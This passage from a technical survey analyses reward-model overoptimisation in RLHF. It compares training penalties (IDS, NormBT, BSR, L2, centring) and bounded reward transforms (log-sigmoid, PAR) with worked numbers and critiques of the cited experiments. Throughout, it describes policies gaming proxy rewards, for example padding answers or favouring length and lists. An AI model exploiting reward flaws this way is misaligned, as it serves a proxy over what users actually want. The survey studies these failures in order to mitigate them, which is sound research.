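The theoretical argument assumes a small β. Frequent comparisons move the scores quickly, so the gap between A and B approaches its true value of 1 while the labels are still close to the original ones. A single comparison moves the scores so slowly that its label drifts to ½ first, after which the comparison has almost no effect. If all scores start at zero, A ends near 0.5, B near −0.5 and C near 0. Zhu and colleagues describe this as penalising rarely seen responses. More exactly, the method ignores weak evidence, so C ranks below the known winner but above the known loser.

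IDS works only if training stops in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that its one stationary point gives every response the same score, however many comparisons the dataset contains, so running it indefinitely would produce the flat reward model described earlier. They also tried a variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence. The true rewards are a stationary point of that variant, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and still overfitted. The language-model experiments used a β of 0.7, far outside the range the theorem on frequent comparisons covers, so the theory supports those results only loosely.

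In those experiments, the gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had 125 million, 1 billion or 3 billion, and the policy had 125 million. Zhu and colleagues sampled labels for Anthropic's dialogue pairs from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so some labels contradicted its ranking. The standard reward models began to overfit after one or two passes, while the test loss with IDS kept falling until it converged. For each method, they ran PPO against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Gold reward declined within a few thousand steps with the standard model and kept growing with IDS.

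The IDS runs are censored, and part of the difference could come from slower drift, since soft labels tend to shrink the scores and both methods used the same KL coefficient. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar loss and accuracy, but their policies still differed substantially in gold reward. This is consistent with an effect of the scale of the scores, but better scores on a few unusual responses could produce the same pattern. A best-of-n test would help distinguish these explanations.

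Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses variance in preference data and that bias may matter too. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the relevant comparisons are frequent, and IDS will learn that preference faithfully.

### Weighting pairs by hidden-state distance

Xie and colleagues point out another imbalance in the Bradley-Terry loss. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the two responses, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of a linear reward head is

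(σ(Δ) − 1) · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The gradient's length is the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. If two pairs both have a gap Δ of 0.8, but the hidden states are 0.5 apart in one pair and 2 apart in the other, the gradient lengths are 0.155 and 0.62. The second pair has four times the influence, although the model's prediction error is the same for both.

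Close pairs of responses can matter a great deal. One example asks for a program that finds the largest prime factor of n. The correct program tests whether each divisor is prime, but the wrong one tests n instead. The programs differ by a single letter, so their hidden states are very similar. The hidden states of a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are usually much further apart.

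Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by the pair's own distance. If the average is 1, the two pairs above get weights of 2 and 0.5, and both gradients have length 0.31. A running average keeps the weights stable as the hidden states change during training. The cancellation is exact only for the reward head. For the layers beneath it, the derivation gives an upper bound under a smoothness assumption. But Xie and colleagues also measured the full gradient and found that it grew with distance among pairs with similar prediction errors.

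NormBT raised the average RewardBench score by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in tests with two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Most of the gain came from Reasoning, where accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. A check with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave a similar gain in Reasoning, of 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and little change elsewhere. Without the running average, the score of the Gemma-2B model trained on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8%, below the standard model's 72.3%.

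In best-of-n tests with up to 402 responses per prompt, NormBT selected responses with higher gold rewards than the standard, margin and smoothing losses. Adding it to each of those losses also improved results, most of all for label smoothing. As with the margin, the improvement must come from better ranking. But the tests end at 5 nats and don't include PPO, so they don't show how much NormBT raises the peak gold reward under stronger optimisation.

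Two responses can also have similar hidden states because they are near-duplicates, in which case the annotator's choice was close to arbitrary and NormBT amplifies noise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that their data excluded pairs with identical ratings. The risk could be more serious in data like Anthropic's, where GPT-4 agreed with the labels of the most ambiguous pairs only slightly more often than chance.

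### Matching probabilities to frequencies

A reward model is calibrated if, for example, the responses to which it gives a 69% chance of winning do win 69% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this, because its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. The Brier score, (1 − σ(Δ))², has the same property. For the example pair it is 0.10, with a slope of −0.13. The Brier score is less sensitive to flipped labels, because its slope is close to zero for pairs that the model ranks very wrongly. At a gap of −4, the slope is −0.03, compared with −0.98 for the Bradley-Terry loss.

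In practice, a network trained for too long becomes overconfident. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, leaves the network unchanged and divides all its scores by a number T that minimises the loss on held-out pairs:

−log σ(Δ/T), with slope (1 − σ(Δ/T)) · Δ/T² with respect to T

A correctly ranked pair pushes T down, and a misranked pair pushes it up. Suppose the model gives 69% to a set of pairs, but annotators agree with it on only 62% of them. For these pairs T settles at 1.63, which reduces the gap from 0.80 to 0.49 and the prediction to 62%.

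Temperature scaling only rescales the scores, so it can make a badly calibrated reward model well calibrated without moving the peak.

"Calibration" can also mean removing a known bias from the scores. Post-hoc calibration against length estimates the average score of responses at each length and subtracts it. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the ranking and so could raise the peak. In the earlier example, the score was quality plus 0.3 times length. If quality and length are unrelated, the average score at a given length is 0.3 times that length, and subtracting it leaves only quality. The padded answer drops from 1.2 to 0, below the good answer's 1.0.

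Like a penalty on a named feature, this correction penalises length too much if longer answers really are better. With a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length, the average score at a given length is 0.8 times that length. The correction then lowers the score of an answer with a quality of 2 and a length of 2 from 2.6 to 1.0, the same score as an average-length answer with a quality of 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* found that a correction of this kind can also worsen length bias among responses to the same prompt.

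### A calibrated model that a policy can exploit

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate on average over some distribution of pairs, but optimisation changes that distribution. A reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on its data and still lead to overoptimisation, as in the following example.

Suppose a reference policy writes three kinds of answer. About half are brief, with a true reward of 0, and about half are detailed, with a true reward of 1. One in 10,000 is padded with repetition and has a true reward of −2. The preference data happens to contain no padded answers. Annotators prefer a detailed answer to a brief one 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1.

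The reward model has learned to score length. It gives brief answers 0, detailed answers 1 and padded answers 3. It predicts a 73% chance that a detailed answer is preferred to a brief one, and a 50% chance for either of two answers of the same kind. These predictions are exactly right on the preference data. A test on 10,000 new pairs from the reference policy would include only about two pairs with a padded answer, so the model's calibration would still look almost perfect.

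| Responses per prompt | Chance of selecting a padded answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −0.90 |

Average true reward peaks at about ten samples and then falls below its starting level. Reinforcement learning fails in the same way. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the optimal policy would write padded answers 81% of the time.

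A reward model can also be poorly calibrated without being exploitable. A model that scored the three kinds of response 0, 10 and −20 would be overconfident, giving detailed answers a win probability of almost 100% instead of 73%. But it would still rank every response correctly, so best-of-n could not exploit it.

Margins and smoothing would not fix the length-based model, because they act only on the pairs in the data. If the score grows with length, a margin that widens the gap between brief and detailed answers would push padded answers even higher. Smoothing would lower all the scores but leave padded answers ranked highest. IDS and NormBT have the same limitation, because the data includes no comparisons showing that padding is bad. A developer could supply such comparisons by sampling from the optimised policy, which often pads its answers, and then retrain the reward model.

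## Centring and limiting scores during reward-model training

The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the loss does not limit the size of the scores either. Several penalties applied during training address one or both problems.

### Drift and growth

Suppose the training data consists of two pairs, each from a different prompt. The table gives the preferred response's score first, and the loss is the sum over both pairs.

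| Change | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Gaps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, 0.4 | −0.3, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.845 |
| Add 10 to pair 1 | 11.2, 10.4 | −0.3, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.845 |
| Double every score | 2.4, 0.8 | −0.6, −1.6 | 1.6, 1.0 | 0.497 |
| Multiply every score by 10 | 12, 4 | −3, −8 | 8, 5 | 0.007 |

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so each prompt's scores can drift up or down independently. Widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores always reduces the loss, even when their ranking stays the same.

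This growth has no limit because the model ranks both pairs correctly, which makes the data separable. If the scores in the second pair were swapped, increasing the scale would raise the loss on that pair, and the overall loss would be lowest with every score multiplied by 0.69. Real preference data contains contradictory labels, but a large network can memorise many of them over several passes. A single pass usually ends before the scores become extreme.

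### Centring each pair

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's two scores:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η (r⁺ + r⁻)²

The paper presents this as an objective to be maximised but adds the penalty, so the sign is presumably a misprint. With η at 0.01, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.026, and scores of 11.2 and 10.4 incur one of 4.67. The penalty pushes both scores equally in the same direction, so it does not directly change the gap between them.

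Eisenstein and colleagues needed a common zero point because they were combining reward models into ensembles. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 10 and 12. An ensemble that takes the lowest score for each response will take both scores from the first model, even though the second ranks the responses the other way. Centring each model's scores for the pair on zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −1 and 1 for the second, so both models affect the result.

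However, centring does not make the models rank responses the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. The reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

The open-source library TRL offers this penalty as an option, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation recommends a coefficient of 0.01 and describes a common alternative, subtracting the model's average score after training. This alternative uses the same constant for all prompts, whereas the penalty centres each pair separately.

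The pairwise penalty does not limit the size of scores if every response appears in only one pair. Scores of 50 and −50 incur no penalty because they sum to zero, just like scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty can limit scores when pairs share responses. If A beats B and B beats C, both pairs can sum to zero only if A and C have the same score, which contradicts the labels. With η at 0.01, the scores in this example settle at about 2.8, 0 and −2.8.

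### Penalising the size of every score

An L2 penalty is proportional to the average squared score:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + μ · ½[(r⁺)² + (r⁻)²]

*Safe RLHF* (2023) adds such a penalty to the loss of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with the aim of improving generalisation and stabilising training. The average squared score of a pair can be split into two parts:

½[(r⁺)² + (r⁻)²] = ¼(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ¼(r⁺ − r⁻)²

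The first part centres the pair, as the pairwise penalty does. The second penalises the gap between the two scores, which gives the loss a finite minimum even on separable data. For a single pair with μ = 0.01, the loss is lowest when the scores are about 1.96 and −1.96, which gives the annotator's choice a predicted probability of 98%.

Label smoothing also sets a finite target for the gap, but it doesn't fix the zero point. Neither method distinguishes a large gap that reflects a real difference in quality from one that reflects a spurious feature. In the PPO test described in the next section, an L2 penalty did not prevent overoptimisation.

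### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It penalises the squared average of all the scores in a training batch:

L_BSR = (average of r over all responses in the batch)²

They add this to the Bradley-Terry loss with a weight λ, usually 0.001, and use batches of 128 pairs. The next table compares the three penalties, before weighting, for a batch of two pairs.

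| Scores | Pairwise penalty | L2 penalty | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5, −5 and 5, −5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 11, 10 and −10, −11 | 441 | 110.5 | 0 |
| 11, 10 and 11, 10 | 441 | 110.5 | 110.25 |

BSR is the weakest of the three constraints. It allows large scores and different zero points for different prompts, as long as the scores in each batch sum to zero.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless describe BSR as penalising unusually large scores. To support this, they give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, but that is the gradient of an L2 penalty. The gradient of the BSR formula is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every response, so it would push a score of −5 further down if the average were positive. The formula and the printed gradient therefore cannot both describe the method. BSR is an L2 penalty if the experiments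 used the printed gradient. If they used the formula, it restrains large scores only indirectly, through its effect on the network's shared weights.

### Hidden-state norms as cause or symptom

Hong and colleagues argue that "excessive dispersion of hidden state norms" is the main source of overoptimisation. A hidden state's norm is its length as a vector. With a linear head w and a hidden state h, the reward is

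r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. Across four base models and four random seeds each, the norm of the head stayed close to 1 throughout training. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore has to widen gaps by changing the hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew during training and became more variable. They compare this to image classifiers, which can become overconfident as their outputs grow. With BSR, the norms varied less and covered a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar data.

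Two hidden states can be far apart and still have the same norm. For example, two vectors of length 3 at right angles are about 4.2 apart. Growing distances between hidden states are therefore not direct evidence that their norms are becoming more dispersed.

The measured norms also seem too similar to explain much of the variation in scores. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model, the plotted norms range from about 174 to 186. As a policy trained against this model, the policy's average reward rose from about 1 to 3. Increasing the norm from 174 to 186 at a fixed angle would raise a score of 3 only to 3.2, so most of the rise must have come from the angle. Dispersion in norms may be a sign of poor generalisation without being its main cause.

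Hong and colleagues also tested three other losses. One pushes preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should increase dispersion. It was less accurate than the Bradley-Terry loss. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches a set limit, was occasionally more accurate. These results fit the hypothesis, but each loss changes other things besides the norms.

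The third loss divides the gap by √((r⁺)² + (r⁻)²), which removes the effect of scale, and it performed worst. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and should be restrained only softly. But the divided gap can never exceed √2, which caps the predicted probability at about 80%, and this cap might explain the poor results. A more direct test would fix the length of every hidden state just before the reward head and leave the rest of training unchanged.

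Further evidence comes from the effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of hidden states uses. It is 10 if the states spread equally over ten directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. For the standard 8-billion-parameter reward model, the effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on the benchmark RM-Bench. For the BSR model, it was 33.5 on the training data and 33.6 on RM-Bench. This suggests that the standard model compressed its training data into fewer directions, but the evidence is again correlational.

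### New prompts and new writing styles

Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model becomes more accurate on familiar data while its accuracy on unfamiliar data stagnates or falls. This is overfitting of the reward model itself, and it can happen before any policy training. It differs from a fall in gold reward as a policy trains. Poor generalisation may cause that fall, but the two need separate measurements.

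Their first experiment used 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by 17 language models. The gold model was ArmoRM, an open reward model, which labelled one pair of responses per prompt for training. Hong and colleagues then tested the reward models in four settings:

- In-domain: the same prompts, with other responses from the same 17 models.
- Prompt-disjoint: new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models.
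- Response-disjoint: the same prompts, with responses from four new models.
- Mutual-disjoint: new prompts, with responses from the four new models.

The in-domain test measures the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. The other tests use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order as the gold model minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A τ of 0.6 means the two models agree on 80% of pairs. Each cell gives the standard result, then the result with BSR.

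| Base model | In-domain (%) | Prompt-disjoint (τ) | Response-disjoint (τ) | Mutual-disjoint (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3, 81.3 | 0.616, 0.620 | 0.512, 0.525 | 0.507, 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2, 84.2 | 0.684, 0.685 | 0.560, 0.562 | 0.557, 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8, 84.9 | 0.679, 0.702 | 0.620, 0.640 | 0.609, 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0, 85.4 | 0.705, 0.720 | 0.592, 0.599 | 0.587, 0.611 |

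BSR helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and more with the larger models, but the effects were small. The largest improvement in τ in the mutual-disjoint setting, 0.024, is equivalent to ranking an additional 1.2% of pairs correctly. New writing styles still lowered τ by much more than BSR raised it. For the standard Qwen2.5-3B model, τ was 0.118 lower when the responses to new prompts came from new models rather than familiar ones, and BSR recovered only about a fifth of that loss.

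### The 8-billion-parameter reward models

The next experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork's collection of 80,000 preference pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer despite differences in style. The better answer has the plainer style in the hard pairs and the more elaborate style in the easy pairs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
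|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

With more regularisation, accuracy rose on the hard pairs, fell on the easy pairs, and hardly changed overall. A reward model with a weaker preference for elaborate answers would show this pattern. Hong and colleagues emphasise the hard pairs because RM-Bench reports that accuracy on them best predicts the quality of the trained policy.

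The standard model was Skywork's published checkpoint, so its training may have differed in other ways. The trend across the three BSR models does not have this problem, and it shows that in this case the penalty changes how the reward model ranks responses rather than only rescaling their scores.

### Training policies with RLOO

Hong and colleagues trained their policies with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. They used two responses per prompt, so each response's advantage was its reward minus the other's, and adding a constant to both rewards would not change the updates. Any benefit of BSR in these runs must therefore come from a change in the ranking of responses or in the size of the gaps between their rewards.

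In the gold-model experiment, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained for five epochs against the Qwen2.5-3B reward models. Gold reward levelled off in the second half of training with the standard model and kept rising with BSR. It did not clearly fall in either run, so the experiment does not show that BSR prevents a decline. There is some evidence that BSR gives a higher peak, since its gold reward rose above the standard model's plateau. Slower movement is unlikely to explain this, because the BSR policy reached its higher reward at a similar or smaller KL distance. But both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, and the advantage may depend on that choice, since the two reward models' scores may have had different scales. Repeating the comparison with several coefficients, or with best-of-n, would test this.

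The 8-billion-parameter reward models were then used to train another policy of the same size. GPT-4 judged the policy's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its judgments were summarised as a length-corrected win rate.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| RLOO with the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| RLOO with BSR, λ = 0.001 | 1,337 | 9.02% |

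The abstract by Hong and colleagues reports a 40% reduction in length and a 7% increase in win rate, but the two figures have different baselines. Length is compared with the policy before RLOO, and win rate with the policy trained with the standard reward model. The 7% is also a relative increase, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.61 percentage points. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts were a simple win or loss, a 9% win rate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the improvement could easily be noise.

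The reduction in length is much larger and harder to dismiss. With InfoRM, shorter responses could mean the policy had moved less from its starting point. Here, responses became much shorter than they were at the start, so the policy must have changed its behaviour. This fits the RM-Bench results, in which BSR weakened the preference for elaborate answers. The policy wrote more concisely without a loss in measured quality, but there is little evidence that quality improved.

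### Growth with graded preferences

Some datasets record how much better the preferred response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models these ratings by learning thresholds on the reward gap along with the reward model. For example, a gap between 0.5 and 2 might correspond to "better", and a gap above 2 to "significantly better".

One might expect graded labels to stop the scores from growing, because a gap that is too large predicts the wrong rating. But the thresholds can grow as well. In their model, the probability of "better" at a gap of 1.2 is

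σ(2 − 1.2) − σ(0.5 − 1.2) = 0.36

Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises this probability to 0.63 and lowers the loss from 1.03 to 0.46. Afsharrad and colleagues prove more generally that if every gap lies between the correct thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 reduces the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so training has no finite optimum.

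Their remedy is an L2 penalty on the thresholds instead of the scores. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset with seven preference levels. Without the penalty, both thresholds and scores kept growing, and the scores of preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs kept moving further apart. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, the scores stabilised, and held-out responses scored between about 0 and 2 if preferred and between about −1 and −2 if rejected. Weights below 0.1 made training unstable, and weights above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. Their main runs lasted eight epochs, so the scores had far more time to grow than in the usual single pass.

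The penalty does not guarantee a finite optimum for every dataset, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that it does. The highest preference level has no upper threshold, so a larger score gap always reduces the loss for pairs at that level. If a dataset contained only such pairs and the model ranked them all correctly, the scores could still grow without limit. In practice, pairs at the middle levels seem to limit the scale of the scores, because the same network scores all the pairs.

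On RewardBench, the graded model made 282 errors and a standard Bradley-Terry model made 433. When the graded model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the standard model. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, which should help policy training. But dividing all the standard model's scores by 7.6 would achieve the same reduction without correcting any errors. The lower error count is better evidence, though the graded model also had more informative labels. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of twelve benchmark comparisons against margins, weights and soft labels based on the same ratings.

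### What a penalty on scores can change

In general reinforcement learning, "reward centring" usually means subtracting the average reward received so far while the policy trains. This is useful in tasks that continue indefinitely. If future rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, a constant reward of 1 per step adds 100 to the estimated value of every state, which can make the differences between states hard to learn. Subtracting the average removes the constant without changing how the reward function ranks outcomes. The penalties described here are applied while the reward model is being trained and can change that ranking.

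Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the best policy under a KL penalty, and limiting the size of the scores acts like raising the KL coefficient. Centring could still make PPO more stable, because the critic has less to learn when scores are centred around similar values across prompts.

Only a change in the ranking can raise the best-of-n peak, and whether a penalty changes the ranking depends partly on the network's design. If the reward head has a bias term, which adds the same constant to every score, training could satisfy BSR by adjusting only the bias, leaving the ranking unchanged. The head in Hong and colleagues' formula has no bias, so centring the scores requires changing the head's weights or the hidden states, which can affect the ranking. A pairwise penalty is harder to satisfy with a bias alone, because different prompts may need different corrections.

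These penalties limit scores only on the training data. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for each standard deviation of length, and all the training responses are within two standard deviations of the average length. Length then changes their scores by at most 1 in either direction, and an L2 penalty on those scores is small. A policy that learned to write responses ten standard deviations longer than average would still gain 5 points. To guarantee a limit on that gain, the developer has to bound the reward that the policy receives.

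## Bounded reward transforms during policy training

A developer who already has a reward model can limit the policy's reward by transforming each score before policy training uses it. Five transforms recur in the literature:

mean-standard-deviation scaling: (r − μ) / s

clipping: r, kept between μ − s and μ + s

min-max scaling: (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

log-sigmoid of a centred score: log σ(r − r₈₅)

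Preference as Reward (PAR): σ(r − r_ref)

Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores so far. The last two transforms compare the response with the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues usually subtract the 85th percentile of those responses' scores, r₈₅. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a single sampled response, r_ref, and average the results if they have several such responses.

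### Where each transform stops rewarding higher scores

Suppose the scores so far have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2, a minimum of −4 and a maximum of 6. For one prompt, the reference response scores 0 and the 85th percentile is 1. The table gives the transformed reward at five scores, with the slope in brackets. The slope is the extra reward per extra point of score.

| Transform | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
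|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 (1) | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Mean-standard-deviation | −1.5 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.5 (0.5) | 3 (0.5) |
| Clipping | −2 (0) | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Min-max | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.5 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.1) | 1 (0.1) |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 (0.98) | −1.31 (0.73) | −0.69 (0.50) | −0.13 (0.12) | −0.01 (0.01) |
| PAR | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.73 (0.20) | 0.95 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.002) |

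Only the log-sigmoid and PAR level off gradually. Min-max scaling keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but it is linear, and its slope falls only when a new extreme score widens the range. With clipping, the reward abruptly stops rising at an upper limit, but that limit isn't permanent because the clipping range moves with the policy's average score. If the average rises from 0 to 5, the range moves from [−2, 2] to [3, 7].

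The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so the policy keeps a strong incentive to improve poor responses. PAR is flat at both ends, so making a very bad response slightly better barely raises the reward.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues chose their transform by asking what policy a developer would want. Their answer is one that writes like the reference policy but produces only responses that people would judge good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

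π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

If training maximises a reward u with a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(u/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy. When λ is 1 and u = log P(good | x, y), this policy is π₀ conditioned on the response being good. A smaller λ makes the policy more selective. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the two responses, so the reward should be log σ(r − r_ref).

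In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With λ at 1, training on the untransformed score multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller increase seems sensible, because a learned reward model is unlikely to distinguish two such responses reliably. But the protection depends on λ, and at 0.005, the value in PAR's main experiment, the log-sigmoid would multiply the odds by 6.

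The reference response sets the level at which the reward begins to flatten. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". No stock answer is helpful for every prompt, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained a model to predict the 85th percentile of their scores.

They tested the transform with PPO on a small PaLM 2 policy and reward models of 220 million parameters. At every KL distance measured, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than the untransformed score, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. It also reduced how often the policy formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly. Both parts of the transform were necessary. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because it only adds a constant to each prompt's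 scores, and a log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than no transform.

These curves show a real improvement in win rate at matched KL distance, but the measure favours the method. For helpfulness, a response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of the reference policy's responses. The transform stops rewarding gains at about the same level, so it directs training towards responses still below the threshold. Average gold reward also counts improvements above the threshold, so it might show a smaller benefit. The PaLM 2 judge compared responses with random samples from the reference policy, so its results are less closely tied to the transform.

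### Combining several rewards

Developers often want a response to be both helpful and harmless, so they usually add the scores for the two properties, perhaps with weights. Wang and colleagues object that a very high score on one property can then make up for failure on the other.

Suppose response A beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Response B does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The untransformed scores, relative to the references, are 2.20 and 2.20 for A and −0.20 and 4.60 for B. Both totals are 4.39, so the responses rank equally when the scores are summed.

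Adding log-sigmoids is the same as multiplying probabilities:

log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) = log [σ(z₁) · σ(z₂)]

If the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both properties. The product is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so when λ is 1, training favours A by a factor of 1.8.

The independence assumption matters little in this example. Whatever the correlation between the judgements, A's chance of being good on both properties is between 80% and 90%, and B's is between 44% and 45%. The assumption matters more for middling responses. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0% to 50%.

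Transforming scores before adding them can change which response ranks first, unlike transforming a single score, so it could raise the best-of-n peak. In best-of-n tests with up to 191 samples (a KL distance of 4.3 nats), summed log-sigmoids produced more responses that beat the reference policy's median on both properties than the best weighted sum did. The advantage was much larger under PPO at high KL distances, where policies trained on the weighted sum got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the best-of-n gain mainly to the better combination of the two properties, because there is little overoptimisation so close to the reference policy.

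### The principles behind PAR

PAR is the reward model's predicted probability that a response beats the reference response, so a policy trained with PAR maximises its predicted win rate against the reference policy. The average reward starts at exactly 0.5, because the policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, and it can never exceed 1.

Fu and colleagues based PAR on two principles, that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. An earlier version of their work listed centring as a third principle. They also considered steeper sigmoids, a polynomial and the hyperbolic tangent. The hyperbolic tangent equals 2σ(2z) − 1, so it differs from a steeper sigmoid only in scale and zero point. They leave open how quickly the reward should level off.

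The right steepness depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores all lie within 0.1 of the reference response's, the sigmoid is almost a straight line and does little except divide them by four. If they differ by tens of points, almost every response gets a reward near 0 or 1. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adapts to this by setting a separate bound for each prompt. In one version, the bound is 1.5 times the range of scores in a sample from the base policy, up to a global maximum. This stops the method from exaggerating differences between responses with similar scores.

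The first principle is partly meant to keep PPO's critic stable, since large errors in its predictions can lead to erratic policy updates. Fu and colleagues support the principle with a bound on the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given token onwards:

Var(return) ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and every token's reward lies between −1 and 1. Their experiments used a γ of 0.999, which puts the limit at a million. Untransformed scores with a standard deviation of 2 have a variance of only 4, so the theorem does not show that PAR reduces variance. A much tighter bound is available. PPO pays the transformed reward only at the last token, so apart from the KL penalty the return lies between 0 and 1, and its variance cannot exceed 0.25. Either bound would apply equally to min-max scaling, so neither explains an advantage for the sigmoid. The measured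 critic loss is better evidence, and it was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the untransformed score.

### The main comparison

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on preferred responses from UltraFeedback and used the result as the reference policy. They also trained a reward model from the same base, and it ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then ran PPO for one epoch of about 33,000 prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.005. PAR used ten reference responses per prompt.

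The baselines included three methods that change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models. ODIN trains separate heads for quality and length and uses only the quality head for policy training. The third, from *Safe RLHF*, adds an L2 penalty on the reward model's scores, with a coefficient of 0.005. After the epoch, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the reference policy on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length.

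| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 |
| WARM | 60.7 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Untransformed, clipping, L2 penalty, ODIN | About 0 |

A win rate near zero means the policy has broken down. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, a policy trained on the untransformed score wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". The log-sigmoid policy ended slightly worse than the reference policy, with a win rate of 47.6%, although the log-sigmoid transform performed strongly in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

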